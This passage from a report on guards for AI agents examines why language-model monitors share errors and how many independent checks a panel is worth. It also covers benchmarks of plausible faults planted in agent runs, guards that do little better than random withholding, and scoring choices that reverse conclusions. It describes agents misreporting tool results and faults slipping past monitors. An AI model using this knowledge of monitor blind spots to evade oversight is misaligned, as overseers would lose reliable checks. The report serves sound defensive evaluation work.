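| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second language model halved the number of missed actions, but an independent check would have cut it by about 90%. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent checks,

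*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share of dangerous actions that all the checks miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two independent checks give *n* = 2, and two identical ones give *n* = 1. The two language models in the table were worth about 1.3 checks, and the rules with a language model about 2.1.

The rules match patterns in the text of an action, so their mistakes have different causes from a model's. They still missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud administration. On another set of cases, where every check missed most of the dangerous actions, the mistakes of the rules and the models were only about halfway to independence. Part of the overlap between models' mistakes comes from cases that are hard for any judge. Yang's estimates of that part range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, so it is unclear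 how much of the overlap reflects similarities between the models themselves.

A guard's accuracy alone doesn't show what it adds to other checks. When Yang gave AgentTrust extra rules for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that a panel of three language models had missed.

Repeating the same check is even less useful, because the faults that survive the first check are the ones that such checks tend to miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this effect, and cites a study by Tsui in which 64.5% of models' own errors survived their checks, although the models caught the same errors when they came from outside. Suppose a guard misses 5% of ordinary faults but 80% of those in its blind spot, and one fault in five is in the blind spot. Its overall miss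 rate is 20%, as in the earlier refund example. More checks of the same kind then give:

| Number of checks | Faults missed | Faults missed if the checks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 13% | 4% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.8% |

A guard from a different company can still share many of the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

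Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. A guard that works out the answer itself can miss an agent's mistake in the same way.

A majority vote among models does not reliably catch wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. A vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

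Statistics gives a rough limit for such panels. If the errors of *n* judges all have correlation ρ with one another, the panel carries as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However large the panel, this number stays below 1/ρ, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of language models. The median correlation between Yang's judges was 0.43. Five judges with that correlation count as 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would count as only about 2.3. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which would put the ceiling at 1.3.

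A different model can find some faults that the first misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by another company's model found 56.7%.

That benefit may have come from using a capable reviewer rather than a different one, because two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. In research that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites, combining different models made the result more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently.

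When an operator adds a second guard, these results favor checking against a rule or trusted record, where one exists, over using another model. Where only a model can judge, the best option is a capable one from a different model family, but the operator should not multiply the two guards' miss rates to estimate how often both will miss a fault.

### Faults that look right

Some faults are hard for almost any model to detect because nothing about them looks wrong. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, errors of meaning in code did more damage than broken syntax. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 language models could find such hard-to-spot faults in recorded agent runs.

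To build the test, a model changed one step in each real run. In the changed step, the agent might plan from an unsupported assumption, call a tool with the wrong values, or misread what a tool returned. In one case, a database returned the ID number 5 and the agent reported 8. In a subtler case, an agent looking for a film with an Australian actor decided to search Australian productions first, which sounds sensible but has no basis in the task. The model then rewrote the later steps to fit the change. This makes the test harder than looking for a contradiction, because the later steps are consistent with the mistake.

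The models had to decide whether each run contained such a fault and, if so, identify the first faulty step. About half of the runs were sound, so guessing would score about 50% on the first question. The score for the first faulty step covers only the faulty runs that the model had flagged:

| | English runs | Chinese runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best model: runs judged correctly | 72.4% (GPT-5.4) | 64.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
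| Other 13 models: runs judged correctly | 52.8% to 72.3% | 45.6% to 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: first faulty step identified | 76.2% | 54.9% |

On the Chinese runs, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within five points of guessing. On average, the models flagged 76% to 86% of the faulty runs, depending on how obvious the fault was. To score so low overall, they must also have flagged a large share of the sound runs, probably about half or more, which was a bigger problem than the faults they missed.

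Average accuracy at finding the first faulty step fell from 56.0% for obvious faults to 45.4% for subtle ones. Unless a guard finds the right step, it can't undo or explain the mistake after raising an alarm. Faulty plans were the hardest to detect. The models flagged 73.3% of them, compared with 82.4% of faulty tool calls and 83.9% of misread results. Unlike a misread result, a bad plan may not conflict with any record in the run.

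The test probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. When people inspected a sample of the altered runs, they judged 84.1% of the changes in Chinese and 92.2% of those in English to be valid, so some of the faults may not have been faults. The faults were also artificial. Models that flagged more of them also tended to flag more errors in a separate set of real agent errors, but their overall accuracy in the two tests was almost unrelated. Training two small models on such faults raised their scores on this test but lowered them on the real errors.

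A plausible fault can also do a lot of damage once it gets past a guard. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one value in an agent's first tool call to another valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In runs where no tool call produced an error message, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents rarely recovered by noticing that a report was for the wrong city and repeating the call correctly.

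A guard that watched for tool errors also missed the change. It raised an alarm in 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of unaltered runs of the same tasks. The altered call was valid, so there was no error to detect. Gurram suggests comparing the values in the call with the user's request, which would expose the wrong city.

### Would a random guard do as well?

Gurram also measured this guard's effect on the agents' answers in 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini. The guard withholds an answer after the second failed tool call, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. It withheld 33.5% of the answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

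This looks like a large improvement, but withholding any answers reduces the number of wrong ones. A guard that withheld the same share at random would have left

55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%.

Only about 4 of the 23 points came from detecting wrong answers, and the other 19 came from giving fewer answers. The check for tool errors picked out wrong answers fairly well, but the check on numbers did worse than chance, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. The guard as a whole was no better than random when the agents were three open models.

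Even the 4 points depend on how Gurram scored the answers. Gurram first counted an answer as right if it shared certain words with a reference text, but the reference texts only described the tasks, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and did not give the correct answers. Gurram then wrote a program that works out what the tools should have returned and checks the agent's calls and figures against that.

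With the new scoring, the guard withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the agent without a guard got 100 of these wrong. Random choice would be expected to pick out 130 wrong answers. This leaves no evidence that the guard could identify wrong answers, though it does not prove that the guard was worse than chance, because the agent's answers vary from run to run. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the guard reduced hallucinations in every model that calls tools.

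The scoring method changed other conclusions too:

| Scoring method | Gemini 2.0 Flash: answers counted as right | Effect of one altered value on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words with a reference text | 63.4% | −3.2 points |
| Majority of three language models | 29.4% | +2.5 points |
| Recomputing the tool results | 5.6% | +22.0 points |

Gemini 2.0 Flash usually reported a result without running any tool. Its answers mentioned the right city, so word matching accepted them. Human graders were not reliable either, because they worked from the same reference texts. In 18 cases, a majority of the three graders disagreed with Gurram's program. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 of these cases and the graders in none.

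The exact figures apply to older models, simulated tools and an agent framework that itself caused many errors. Gurram also developed the program partly on the data it scored. But the comparison with random intervention is relevant to any guard. In Vasudev and colleagues' tests, the critic was hardly better than random interruptions at the same frequency. RIDAR's 36.8% has no such comparison, so some of the improvement may come simply from making agents recheck their work.

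The definition of a miss can matter just as much. In Yang's study, a judge could refer an action to a person instead of blocking or allowing it, and GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Yang measured what the rules and a fourth language model each added to every possible panel of three, and summed the extra actions they caught:

| How Yang counted a referral | Added by the rules | Added by a fourth language model |
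|---|---|---|
| As a catch | 31 | 21 |
| As a miss | 86 | 22 |

The right way to count depends on whether a person is there to answer the referral, and the choice of method reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A published miss rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it states how misses were counted. These figures were also measured without a determined attacker, although a guard that reads untrusted text can be attacked through that text.

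Even a careful measurement applies only to the models tested. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in most of these the substitution was visible only in one field of the call records. An operator who does not check that field may be running a different guard from the one they tested. The guarded agents also change, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.
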